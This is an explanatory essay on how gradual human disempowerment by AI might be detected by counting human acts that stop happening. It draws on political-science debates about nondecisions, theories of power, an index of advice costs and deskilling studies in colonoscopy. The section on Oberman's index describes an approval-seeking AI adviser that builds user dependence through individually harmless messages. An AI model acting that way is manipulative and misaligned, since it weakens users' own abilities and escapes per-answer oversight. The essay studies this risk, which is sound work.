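# Detecting gradual human disempowerment through things that quietly stop happening

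## What is gradual disempowerment, and why might it show up as things that stop happening?

Gradual disempowerment is a step-by-step loss of human influence over large social systems, such as the economy, the state and culture, without a sudden takeover by machines. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gave the idea its name. The paper came out in January, and a version appeared that year at ICML, a major machine-learning conference.

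Most earlier writing on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) dealt with people who misuse AI, for instance to build new bioweapons, or with AI systems that hide their aims and then seize power abruptly. Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower route that requires no plotting by AI systems and no sudden jump in their abilities. Companies, ministries and households hand over one task at a time because a machine does it better or more cheaply. After enough of these steps, people can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. They might still be numerous and well off, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, and the law might still name them as in charge.

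Gradual disempowerment could produce few events to report, because much of it would consist of people no longer doing things, such as making certain decisions, creating certain jobs or carrying out certain checks. Whether anyone could detect disempowerment by looking for such gaps depends on how it is supposed to happen.

### The argument

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees this. One reason they do is that people steer these systems on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The other is that the systems depend on human work and thought. A government that relies on income tax has a reason to keep its people healthy, educated and employed, whatever its leaders privately think of them. Staff leave an employer who treats them badly enough. Nobody designed this second kind of influence, and hardly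 anyone thinks about it. Kulveit and colleagues write that its importance is "hard to recognize because we have never seen its absence".

States have seized property, revoked rights and organised genocide while depending on human labour, so dependence on people does not guarantee that an institution will treat them well. Kulveit and colleagues accept this, but argue that even those regimes needed people, which gave people some hold over them and eventually brought the regimes down if they failed to meet basic needs. Dependence on people therefore limits how badly an institution can treat them over the long run.

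Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken institutions' dependence on people by becoming a competitive alternative to them in almost every social role, including labour, decision-making, art and companionship. In one of their examples, a state that draws its revenue mainly from taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented. Elections might continue, but the state's revenue would no longer depend on how well its voters were doing. Institutions also already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff have.

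Competition can produce this result even if nobody wants it. A firm that keeps people in roles where a machine costs less will lose business to a firm that uses the machine, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressure on governments and producers of culture. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) apply this reasoning to armed forces in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. A commander choosing between a human-controlled system and a faster, perhaps cheaper automated one will tend to pick the automated system, and in an arms race, refusing to do so can look irresponsible.

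Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that gain from replacing people will have growing wealth to spend on shaping policy and public opinion. The pressure to replace people would then spread from the economy to the state and culture, making each hard to measure alone. It would also become harder for one part of society to correct another, for example by using the state to protect human jobs. They think the loss of human influence could become permanent and could plausibly end in human extinction.

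Every step of this argument is conditional. It depends most on the claim that institutions serve people largely because they need them, which is also the hardest claim to test, since no society has ever run without human labour. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), among other critiques, disputes the mechanisms, and a good deal of delegation to machines is sensible. But if the argument is right, we should be able to observe human participation declining in many places, mostly for reasons that look good locally.

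### Why the loss could be quiet

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would not necessarily notice gradual disempowerment and coordinate to stop it, mainly because pressure in one system spills into the next. There are also more mundane reasons, related to how organisations keep records.

Records list what people did. A payroll lists employees and a court register lists rulings, but no office records the trainees it would have taken on, or the rulings a judge would have made differently, without software. When people stop doing something, it usually shows up as a shorter list, which has many possible causes.

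Each step also looks like it saves money, and often it does. The benefit of having a person in the loop tends to be concentrated in rare cases, but the salary has to be paid every month. Fujimoto and Benz recall the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty in September 1983 when a satellite warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Procedure required him to notify the leadership, but he instead judged the warning a false alarm. He was right; the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected on clouds for launches. In an ordinary year, an efficiency review of Petrov's post would have found that he only passed on what the computer already showed.

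The people affected rarely know that something has stopped happening. A graduate can count her rejections but not the vacancies that employers never advertised. A residents' group may notice that the council no longer writes to consult it, but a group that the council would have consulted for the first time this year sees no change.

Finally, people may keep their roles but lose their influence over the work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, suggests that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win on efficiency while their output drifts away from what people working without AI would have valued, important work will reflect human values less and less, even though it still has a human name on it and a headcount would show no change.

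Some disempowerment would be easy to notice. A mass layoff makes the news, and so does a minister's announcement that software will now decide asylum cases. Slower changes are harder to see, such as when retiring workers aren't replaced, consultations lapse, or officials start signing documents automatically.

### Decisions, posts and reviews

A missing event here is a human act that would have happened under a stated comparison condition but did not. Without a stated comparison, every act that never happened would count. Many missing events fall into three kinds.

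Human decisions are the most direct example of something that can stop happening. The manager of a small supermarket used to walk the aisles each evening and decide how much bread to order. Now software sends the bakery an order automatically. The bread still arrives and the shelves look the same, but the manager no longer makes that decision.

Jobs become scarcer when employers stop creating or refilling them. Suppose an accounting firm has hired two school-leavers every September for twenty years, then one year hires none because software now does the work on which beginners used to learn. Nobody loses a job, but two people who would have started their careers there don't, and they will never know it.

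In a review, one person checks the work of another person or a machine. In many schools, for example, a second teacher re-marks a sample of exam scripts. If marking software takes over and the school stops re-marking the sample, every pupil still gets a grade, and the only loss is the chance that someone would catch a wrong one.

All three can happen in one office, as in this invented example. A benefits office decides 10,000 claims a year. Software suggests an outcome for each claim, and a caseworker accepts or changes it. Caseworkers used to overrule the software in 200 cases a year, or 2%, but now they almost never do. The office still issues 10,000 decisions, each with a caseworker's name at the bottom, and probably issues them faster. Two caseworkers retire, and the office does not advertise their posts. A supervisor who used to reread a batch of refusals every month stops doing so.

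The annual report of this office would look excellent, because output is steady, costs are down, and the backlog may well have shrunk. But people whose claims a caseworker would once have rescued now receive the standard refusal letter. The software may also have improved so much that no claims need rescuing, in which case the missing overrides are good news. The figure of 200 is not enough to tell which explanation is right, but without it nobody would know to investigate.

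### What the original paper would measure

In the part of their paper on mitigating the risk, Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for each of their three systems.

The proposed economic indicators start with the labour share of GDP, the part of national income that goes to workers. The others are the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, the amount of money AI spends without supervision, and how wealth divides between industries that rely heavily on AI and those that rely on people. The cultural indicators include the proportion of widely consumed content that AI produces, how common and how deep relationships between humans and AI have become, and how culture passes from one person to another as AI takes on more creative and social roles. The political indicators include the complexity of legislation, which is a rough sign of whether people can still understand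 it. They also cover the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces, and whether democratic procedures still change outcomes.

"Gradual Disempowerment" acknowledges that we lack outside reference points. A doctor can compare a patient's temperature with that of healthy people, but we have no otherwise identical civilization without AI to compare with ours. The statistics, newspapers and voters we would rely on to judge the change are also changing.

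Most of the measures on the list track machine activity. The labour share and the test of democratic procedures are about people, and the complexity of laws is about what people can follow, but the rest mainly measure how much AI decides, spends, writes or befriends. *Tracking AI Influence*, a website that sets out to monitor the problem, similarly gathers figures on the influence of AI over important social functions. These figures are reasonable to collect, and machine output is easier to measure than human inaction, which leaves no trace. However, the forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that if everyone uses AI to write all of their code, it does not follow that they have lost power in any important sense, and many of them will be glad of the help. The post suggests supplementing adoption figures with interviews and other social research on how people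 use AI in a given field.

In the benefits office, a measure of AI involvement would miss the drop in overrides. Software suggests an outcome for all 10,000 claims both in the year with 200 overrides and in the year with almost none, so the measure is 100% in both years. The opposite mistake, inferring a loss of human action from a rise in AI activity, is just as easy to make. If the office installs a system to answer 5,000 telephone enquiries that used to go unanswered, AI activity jumps, but no human act has gone missing.

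A count of missing human acts would show what people used to do and have stopped doing. Unlike adoption figures, it would depend on a baseline, which is an estimate of something nobody observed: the number of human acts to expect had the change not occurred. Anyone who says that 200 overrides are missing has to defend that estimate.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes how much effective influence people have in a given state of affairs, on a scale from 0 to 1, from how likely a loss of influence is to be permanent. Even a good count of events that have stopped happening is mainly evidence about the first. It provides much less evidence about whether people could regain the influence they had given up, which is the largest question. The scale also doesn't specify how influence is distributed among people, and choosing which forms of influence matter is partly a moral judgement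 that no dataset can settle.

### How far the idea had travelled by late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, gradual disempowerment had reached the general press. CBS News published *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, by Shaun Raviv, on October 19. Its summary line quotes one researcher calling gradual disempowerment "a civilization-scale problem". A day later, Landymore (2026) relayed the story on the technology site Futurism in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*. Landymore quotes Jay Chooi, who runs Robocurve, a company that evaluates the role of robots in workplaces. Chooi had told CBS that gradual disempowerment was at "the very top" of his list. This coverage is evidence that the worry has spread, but not that gradual disempowerment is under way.

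Research on measurement has moved more slowly. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, published in April by the American research institute RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) observed that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking the erosion of human decision-making. They propose quantitative measures based on a model of decision-making by coalitions, which they borrow from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into a collective decision. Several of the theories they discuss treat the problem as urgent because, past a certain point, the skills, institutions and political standing that people would need to recover their role may no longer exist. A measure that reacts only after that point could come too late for people to act on it.

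Fujimoto and Benz have the same worry about armed forces, where human control could shrink in steps so small that nobody detects the loss until authority has already passed to machines. They suggest that methods akin to time-series forecasting, which projects past figures forward, or longitudinal studies, which follow the same people or units for years, might reveal disempowerment before the worst effects arrive. They propose this as a direction for research and have no working method yet. They write that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that defines it clearly, even within the military. Without one, it is not obvious which figures a forecaster should track.

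## Can something that did not happen be studied?

Political scientists debated this question for much of the 1960s and 1970s as part of a dispute over who runs American cities. The dispute began with *Who Governs?* (1961), Robert Dahl's study of decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations in New Haven, Connecticut. According to Lukes's *Power: A Radical View* (2005), Dahl recorded who had started each proposal that went through, who had vetoed someone else's and whose proposals had failed, then ranked people by their share of the successes. Different people ranked highest in different fields, so Dahl concluded that no single elite governed the city.

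### Keeping matters off the agenda

Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, replied that this method only covers matters that reach a decision. People also exercise power when they uphold values and rules of procedure that keep an issue out of public debate. If they do it well enough, nobody can trace the result to a decision on any particular issue.

One of Bachrach and Baratz's footnotes shows why a count of zero is hard to interpret. Richard Lee, the mayor of New Haven, consulted the Citizens Action Commission, which never vetoed any of his proposals. Dahl took this as evidence that the commission had almost no power. Bachrach and Baratz thought it equally plausible that the commission was so powerful that Lee never proposed anything it would dislike. The near-absence of overrides in the benefits office is ambiguous in the same way.

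Dahl also thought a secret ruling clique was improbable, since none of the fifty prominent citizens interviewed for the study had hinted at one. Bachrach and Baratz answered that people can dominate a city without knowing it, because nobody has ever seriously challenged them. In that case, the interviews are only weak evidence that no group dominated the city.

*Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) answers the objection that a "nondecision" is a non-event, which nobody can observe. It concedes that a nondecision is invisible, but argues that a researcher can still observe the grievance and the customs that suppress it. Its example is Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman's study of a small rural town, which they called Springdale. The town's school administrators had serious grievances, but they kept quiet because they knew that farmers' values prevailed there, that the town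 settled everything by unanimous vote and that few of its leaders were professionals. The minutes of town meetings would therefore have shown neither a complaint nor a refusal. Vidich and Bensman found the grievances by studying the town closely.

### "An infinity of alternatives"

The best-known objection came from Nelson Polsby, a defender of Dahl's approach, in a 1963 passage that Lukes quotes. Polsby wrote that for every event that occurs there must be "an infinity of alternatives", and asked which of them a researcher should study. He thought researchers could reasonably study outcomes that a significant number of residents wanted and did not get. But he thought it plainly wrong for outsiders to choose non-events that mattered to them and not to residents.

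Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, was harsher, arguing that the concept of nondecisions made unrealistic assumptions about political life, required data that were difficult or impossible to get, and did not lead to sensible conclusions even when the data existed. Wolfinger also considered a theory that predicts poor residents, left to themselves, would demand better housing. If they don't, either someone's power stopped them or the theory is wrong, and Wolfinger saw no way to tell which.

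Polsby's objection mostly holds for acts that have never taken place anywhere, but it is much weaker if people used to perform the act. A researcher doesn't have to pick the 200 overrides in the benefits office from infinite alternatives, because caseworkers made them every year until they stopped.

Lukes, whose book first appeared in 1974, thought that Polsby and Wolfinger had confused a difficulty of method with a fact about the world, since someone may have exercised power even if we can't show it. But he also thought Bachrach and Baratz had conceded too much. In their 1970 book, they redefined a nondecision as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge, and said that if an observer finds no grievance, open or hidden, the observer must presume that people agree with the way things are.

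Lukes thought this ignored a third form of power, which shapes what people notice and want so that they never form the demand, perhaps because they see no alternative or regard their situation as natural. A patient researcher could find unhappy school administrators in Springdale, but there may be no unhappy people to find where this third form of power is at work.

To show that power kept something from happening, a researcher has to defend a counterfactual, a claim about what people would otherwise have done. Lukes points out that every statement about power contains one, including Dahl's. In an open conflict, the counterfactual is clear because we know what the losing side wanted. Without open conflict, the researcher has to justify the claim that people would have acted differently and identify what prevented them.

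Lukes suggests looking at moments when the pressure lifts, as in Czechoslovakia in 1968, or at how people respond to a chance to escape. India's Untouchables converted in large numbers to Islam, Christianity and Buddhism, which offered them a way out of caste discrimination, so it is hard to believe they had simply accepted their place. Lukes admits such evidence can never be conclusive.

The benefits office could have the same kind of absence. A caseworker who joined after the software arrived may never have considered that a suggestion could be wrong, and would sincerely tell an interviewer that everything is fine. Decisions made during a week when the software was down would be more informative than interviews. If caseworkers granted many claims of a type that the software refuses, at least some of their usual agreement with it was probably habit.

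The argument continued for years. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, complained that Bachrach and Baratz's approach did not help empirical research and only encouraged concern with the minutiae of politics. Bachrach and Baratz (1975), in *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited*, answered that in a reasonably stable political system, power belongs mainly to those who shape its norms, precedents and procedures. They may have been right, but norms are even harder to count than proposals that nobody made. The idea lasted anyway, and Stone (2006) looked back at the 1962 article for a series of commentaries on a "top twenty".

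### Why Gary waited until 1962

Wolfinger's 1971 article stated that nobody had done empirical research explicitly on nondecisions. That same year, Matthew Crenson published *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution*, which set out to explain why many American cities had failed to make a political issue of their dirty air. Lukes discusses the book in detail and considers it a real advance.

Crenson first showed that how polluted cities were and who lived in them did not fully explain why they treated pollution differently. He then compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary did not do so until 1962.

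Gary was a one-company town with a strong party organisation. US Steel had built it and was responsible for its prosperity. East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party organisation when it passed its air pollution ordinance. Crenson argued that US Steel's reputation alone kept the issue from arising in Gary for a long time, because people anticipated how the company would react. For several years after that, the company frustrated attempts to raise it. When Gary finally passed an ordinance, largely because of the threat of state or federal action, US Steel influenced its contents without taking any action on it.

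An activist in Gary recalled that US Steel's executives would nod sympathetically, agree that air pollution was terrible, and then do nothing one way or the other. The activist wished there had been a fight. Dahl's method also depended on open conflict, because a company that neither proposed nor vetoed anything would have scored zero.

Two cities can't establish a general pattern, so Crenson turned to interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Air pollution tended not to gain ground as an issue where industry had a reputation for power, or where industry kept silent about it. A strong party organisation usually held the issue back, because clean air does not provide the specific favours that party machines trade in. But where industry had a great reputation for power, a strong party helped the issue, since the party could use it to bargain for industry's influence. Crenson also found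 that cities preoccupied with industrial development tended to ignore dirty air, so one issue could crowd out another.

The delay is well established, since the two acts are dated thirteen years apart. The explanation is less certain, because Gary and East Chicago differed in both industry and party politics, and a single pair of cities can't separate the two. The wider set of cities helps, but it relies partly on reputation, and Dahl's allies had long objected that a reputation for power does not guarantee control. Crenson answered that reputation itself kept people quiet. That is plausible for Gary, where there is testimony about how the company behaved, but in a correlation across 51 cities, the effect of reputation is harder to distinguish from the effects of other things that powerful industries bring, such as jobs.

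Jobs are also the weak point in the counterfactual. Crenson assumed that people would rather not be poisoned. Lukes agrees, provided that cleaner air would not have meant higher unemployment. That is a big condition in a town that depended on one steel company, and some residents may have kept quiet because they had weighed the risk and preferred their wages. Residents may also have wanted different things. Hurley's *Environmental Inequalities*, a history of industrial pollution in Gary from 1945 to 1980, approaches the subject through conflicting social agendas and has class and race in its subtitle.

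Concern about air pollution was also growing nationally. According to the Encyclopedia of Chicago, it grew in the Chicago region after a disaster killed hundreds of Londoners in 1962, and by 1964 the city was receiving more than six thousand complaints a year about air pollution. A general rise in concern might explain why cities that had held out began to act in the 1960s, but it can't explain why East Chicago acted in 1949 and its neighbour didn't.

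### What makes an absence measurable

Crenson could measure Gary's delay because four conditions were met. The missing act was specific, since a pollution ordinance is a defined act with a date. The occasions for it could be counted, since any polluted city could have passed one. The comparison with East Chicago gave him a reason to expect an ordinance in Gary by about 1949. Finally, if Gary had passed one, the city's records would have contained it. A claim that something is missing is difficult to check unless all four conditions are met.

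A definition should be precise enough that two people going through the same files would reach the same count. In the benefits office, an override could mean that a caseworker changes the suggested outcome before the letter goes out. The office would then have to decide whether to count a case where she leaves the outcome alone but corrects the weekly amount by £3, or one where she sends the claim back for a missing payslip and the software then changes its own suggestion. It can decide either way, as long as it applies the same rules every year. If it starts excluding small corrections halfway through, the recorded number of overrides could fall by half without any caseworker changing her behaviour.

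Researchers also need to count the eligible occasions, the cases in which the act could have taken place. The office's caseworkers overruled the software in 200 of 10,000 claims, a rate of 2%. If a change in the law cuts claims to 5,000 and caseworkers overrule the software in 100 of them, the rate is still 2%, so there is no sign that they have become less active.

An override rate can also mislead if it leaves out the claims that people no longer see. Suppose the office lets the software settle 7,000 simple claims alone and sends only 3,000 to caseworkers, who overrule it in 60. They still change 2% of the claims they see, so a report on their work would show no change. Across all 10,000 claims, though, overrides have fallen from 200 to 60, or from 2% to 0.6%. Detecting this loss of human decisions requires counting the claims settled by software alone.

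Last year's 200 overrides may be the wrong baseline. If a new version of the software makes half as many mistakes, caseworkers who are as alert as before will find only about 100 to correct. If they then make 20 overrides, about 80 are missing, compared with 180 if last year's figure is the baseline. An analyst could estimate the baseline from earlier years, similar offices or a trial, but has to say which and why. This estimate puts a number on Lukes's counterfactual, and it partly answers Polsby's objection because other people can dispute the number.

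Finally, the record has to be able to capture the act. If the office's database stores both the software's suggestion and the final outcome, every override shows up as a mismatch between the two. If it stores only the outcome, a year with 200 overrides looks the same as a year with none. Even a database that stores both can miss some interventions, because some caseworkers might ring the technical team and have a suggestion corrected before they open the claim, which leaves no mismatch. An act's detection probability is the chance that it appears in the record if it took place. If that chance falls, human activity will appear to fall too.

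A demand that never forms, as in Lukes's third form of power, can leave no record. The best a researcher can do is find a comparable place where the demand did form, as Crenson did with East Chicago.

### Ceased, moved, never begun, or hollow

A fall in how often people do something can have several explanations, even when it is well measured. Imagine a hospital pharmacist who used to telephone doctors 300 times a year about dangerous combinations of drugs and now makes no calls. The prescribing software may be blocking dangerous combinations before they reach her, so she has nothing to call about. Or they may still reach her, and she has stopped looking because the screen shows a green tick. The number of calls is zero in both cases, so only a count of the dangerous prescriptions that reach her would show which explanation is right.

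Sometimes an act that seems to have stopped has only moved elsewhere. Overrides in the benefits office might fall from 200 to 50 while a tribunal of human judges reverses 150 more refusals. People still correct the software as often as before, but later, and only for claimants who have the energy to appeal.

A harder case is an official who studies caseworkers' old overrides and rewrites one rule in the software, so that 150 claims a year now come out as caseworkers would have decided them. It seems reasonable to say that the judgement has moved to her for as long as she keeps checking how the rule affects people. If she leaves and nobody reviews the rule again, it is more accurate to say that the judgement has stopped, even though no figure changes on the day she leaves.

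If an act never began, there is no decline to detect. Gary had no ordinance in 1948 and none in 1955, so its own figures would have stayed at zero. Undark (2020) reports a less clear-cut example from the neighbourhoods around the Shenango Coke Works, where decades of complaints and requests from residents led to monitoring of some pollutants and a study between 2005 and 2008. The official record would not list any further studies that nobody undertook, but the complaints would still be evidence that people wanted answers, which is the kind of evidence Polsby was willing to accept.

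The benefits office would face this problem if it introduced a new benefit and let software decide every claim from the first day. No caseworker would have overruled a decision on it, so there would be no earlier rate of overruling to compare with. The office could use the rate from an older benefit with similar rules, but critics could fairly question how similar the two are.

Acts that continue in form only are the hardest to detect from counts, because the counts stay high. Suppose a bank requires a credit officer to sign every large loan that its software approves, and she has signed 2,000 and refused none. Her review may have become a formality that no longer changes any outcome. Or her colleagues may know that she would refuse a bad loan, and so never send her one. The New Haven commission presented the same puzzle. More signatures won't show which explanation is right. To find out,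 someone would have to send her a loan that she ought to refuse.

### When the total grows

A rising total can also hide a fall in human acts. Say the benefits office takes over the work of two neighbouring offices and now decides 30,000 claims a year instead of 10,000. Caseworkers used to read every claim, but now they read 8,000 and the software settles the other 22,000. The number of claims read by a person has fallen by a fifth, and their share of the total has fallen from 100% to about 27%. An annual report that gave only the total would show neither decline.

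If caseworkers read 12,000 of the 30,000 claims instead, the number read by a person has risen by 2,000 while the share has dropped to 40%. Whether anything is missing depends on the comparison. Nothing is missing compared with the office's own reading the year before, but 18,000 readings are missing under a rule that a person should read every claim. If the neighbouring offices had always let software settle most of their claims, the merger itself may have removed few or no human decisions. An analyst needs the count, the share and the history of the claims the merger brought in, and a published total includes none of these.

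## When is a missing human act a loss of control, and when is it sensible delegation?

Suppose an analyst has settled on a baseline for the benefits office and shown that 80 overrides are missing. It doesn't follow that anyone has less power. People give up tasks all the time and are better off for it, and an indicator that treated every such case as disempowerment would be useless. The step from "people do this less" to "people have less power" needs several premises:

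1. People perform an act less often than they would have under the comparison condition.
2. The act used to make a difference to outcomes.
3. Outcomes now follow people's wishes less closely.
4. People could not take the task back if they wanted to.

Counting can show that people act less often. Concluding that they have lost control also requires premises about what the act did and what replaced it, and each of these can be false.

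The British monarch gives assent to every bill that Parliament passes, and no monarch has refused since 1708. Ending the practice would remove one human act per law but hardly any human power, because assent stopped making a difference long ago. The monarch's power also passed to other people, so humanity as a whole did not lose control.

An airline passenger doesn't fly the plane, but it takes her where she chose to go, far more safely than if she were at the controls. The outcome follows her wishes better because she takes no part in the flying. Whether she can reverse her decision to delegate depends on the timing, since she can't take over in mid-air but can refuse to board the next flight.

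A shop owner who leaves the daily work to a manager stops making hundreds of decisions. This is delegation, which means handing a task to another person or a machine while keeping the right to take it back. If she can read the accounts and dismiss the manager, she has lost little control. But if after ten years only the manager understands the suppliers and the prices, she still has the legal right to dismiss the manager, but doing so might ruin the shop. She makes no daily decisions in either case, so counting them would not show which case she is in.

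Now suppose this irreplaceable manager runs the shop exactly as the owner wishes. Theories of power differ on whether the owner has lost anything.

### What counts as having power

The simplest criterion is participation, which assumes that people have power over what they take part in. Participation is easy to count, but by this measure a constitutional monarch who by convention approves every bill has more control than a taxi passenger who chooses the destination but doesn't drive.

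The economist Amartya Sen separates direct control from effective power. Alkire (2008), in *Concepts and Measures of Agency*, explains that people have direct control when they make the choices and run the procedure themselves, whether or not they get the result they want. They have effective power when results come out "in line with what we would have chosen and because of it", whoever does the work. The last condition means that if a program that sets a city's bus routes happens to pick the ones residents would have picked, the residents have effective power only if different wishes would have produced different routes.

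Alkire found that most surveys measured direct control. In the Demographic and Health Surveys, for example, interviewers ask women who usually decides about their health care or large household purchases. A woman who answers "my husband" may resent that he decides, or be glad not to be bothered. Alkire therefore discusses a question that Alsop and Heinsohn recommended asking about every decision the respondent doesn't make: "if you wished to make decisions with respect to X, could you?"

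An interviewer could ask caseworkers the same question, but a caseworker who has not overruled the software for three years could be wrong about whether she has the time, permission or knowledge to do so. Alkire wants objective indicators of effective power as well, but admits that effective power is harder to measure than direct control because measuring it involves predicting what other people would do.

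The philosopher Philip Pettit sets a stricter standard in *Republicanism* (1997), by which you are free only if nobody can interfere with you arbitrarily, whether or not they ever do. The owner with the obedient, irreplaceable manager has effective power but is not free in this sense. A defender of Pettit could say that the passenger is free, even though the pilot could fly her anywhere, because licensing rules, a second pilot and air traffic control keep the pilot's power from being arbitrary. On this view, who can hold a machine to account matters more than how many tasks it has taken over.

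*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It excludes goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising. Whoever sets a goal can use other people or machines to reach it, so a vehicle's passenger and its owner can both be in control. Control also has levels. In one of the paper's examples, a delivery company sets the routes while its drivers decide how to drive them. If the drivers had to follow software instructions on how to drive, they would lose control at their level, but the company might lose none.

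Chin and colleagues also list the inability to change goals as one way to lose control. Suppose a new law entitles carers to more money, and nobody at the benefits office can work out how to make the software apply it. The office has lost control, even if every decision under the old law was correct. But this loss becomes visible only when someone tries to change something, so a year without such attempts provides almost no evidence either way. Chin and colleagues leave the meaning of "plausibly" and "reliably" to the context, so two analysts could apply their definition to the same office and disagree.

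### An index of what advice costs

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, offers a mathematical measure for a person who takes advice from an AI system that can only talk. It compares what the person could have attained alone with what they can attain while advised, and it values both by the goals they had at the start. In simplified notation, the index at time t is

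Disₜ = A₀ − Bₜ

where A₀ is the value the person could have secured at the outset without the adviser, and Bₜ is the value they can expect from time t onwards, given how the adviser actually behaves. A positive number means that the person is worse off.

Oberman splits the index into three parts, using two more quantities. Aₜ is what the person could secure alone from the situation they are in by time t. Wₜ is what they could still guarantee themselves if the adviser turned as harmful as possible. Then

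Disₜ = (A₀ − Aₜ) + (Aₜ − Wₜ) − (Bₜ − Wₜ)

The first bracket is the harm already done by past advice that led the person into a worse position. The second is the guarantee the person has lost by relying on the adviser. The third offsets these losses when the adviser does better than the worst case.

The benefits office example shows why it helps to keep the parts separate. Suppose caseworkers would decide 9,500 of the 10,000 claims correctly alone and 9,700 with the software. Assume also that one year's decisions don't affect the next year's, so the first bracket is zero. The index is 9,500 − 9,700 = −200, which means the software helps.

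Now suppose that caseworkers follow the software in 90% of claims, whatever it suggests. If every suggestion were wrong, they would decide only 950 claims correctly, which is 95% of the 1,000 they still judge for themselves. The lost guarantee is 9,500 − 950 = 8,550 claims, and the credit for good behaviour is 9,700 − 950 = 8,750. The total is still 8,550 − 8,750 = −200. An office that relied on the software much less could have the same total, but it would lose far fewer correct decisions if the software went wrong.

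A real office would notice the errors long before every suggestion was wrong, so 8,550 is an upper limit on its exposure. Oberman's model leaves out people who use advice to form a different plan, and Oberman shows that the model's upper limits overstate the loss for them.

The 90% in this example corresponds to Oberman's ε, the share of behaviour that follows the advice. The share of suggestions that caseworkers accept is a different measure, because it also includes sound suggestions that they checked before accepting.

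In the model, reliance grows with use and fades with disuse:

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)εₜ + η(1 − εₜ)

η is how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades. If η is 0.1 and reliance doesn't fade, ε rises from 0 to 0.10 after one message and to 0.19 after two. Oberman's everyday example is someone who asks an assistant for driving directions, stops checking them because they are usually right, and a year later can't work out the route alone.

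An adviser that earns approval from its user may have a reason to build reliance. A message that encourages dependence is slightly less useful and earns less approval now, but a reliant user approves more readily later. Whether the adviser gains approval overall depends on how long the relationship lasts. With one set of numbers, its best strategy never includes building reliance in sessions of 15 rounds, but does in sessions of 16. Each message can look harmless, so checking answers one at a time would not reveal the strategy.

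This result is theoretical, and the index also has practical limits. It treats what people want as fixed, so it leaves out Lukes's third form of power. It also treats what people can do alone as fixed, although Oberman acknowledges that skill decays with disuse. An analyst who measured the baseline afresh each year could be misled. If caseworkers' unaided score fell from 9,500 to 9,000 while the assisted score stayed at 9,700, the index would move from −200 to −700. The software would seem to have become more helpful, when the staff had become worse at working without it.

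### Taking a decision back

Retained control is the practical ability to inspect, overrule and take back what one has delegated. An analyst can check for it by asking who, if anyone, could take the decision back, how much effort and money that would require, and whether they still have the skill.

People in the benefits office can take back different kinds of control, depending on their role. A caseworker can change the outcome of one claim. A manager may be able to switch the software off, but perhaps only the supplier can change a rule. A claimant can do none of this and has to appeal.

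An office's ability to take decisions back from an automated system often depends on its staff. If a caseworker needs an hour to decide a claim unaided, 10,000 claims a year require about six full-time caseworkers working 1,600 hours each. An office that has kept only two has the right to take back every decision but the staff to handle about a third of them. That fraction falls each time someone retires and the office doesn't fill the post, even though its contract with the supplier still allows it to turn the system off.

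### Do people lose the skill?

The best-known evidence on skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to flag growths. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others, so the study could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

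The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients, so about 39 findings are missing. This estimate assumes the two groups of patients were alike, but the later patients were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, and more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detection were about 31% lower.

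The study has drawn a lot of criticism. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Busier or more tired doctors might find fewer growths without having lost any skill. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might have changed their habits instead.

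*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists further objections, including that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel and that its secondary measures did not fall significantly. The second objection is only partly convincing. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, which narrowly missed statistical significance in a fairly small study. But the number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, which is evidence against a serious loss of skill.

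A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it, which after adjustment was no real change from their starting rate.

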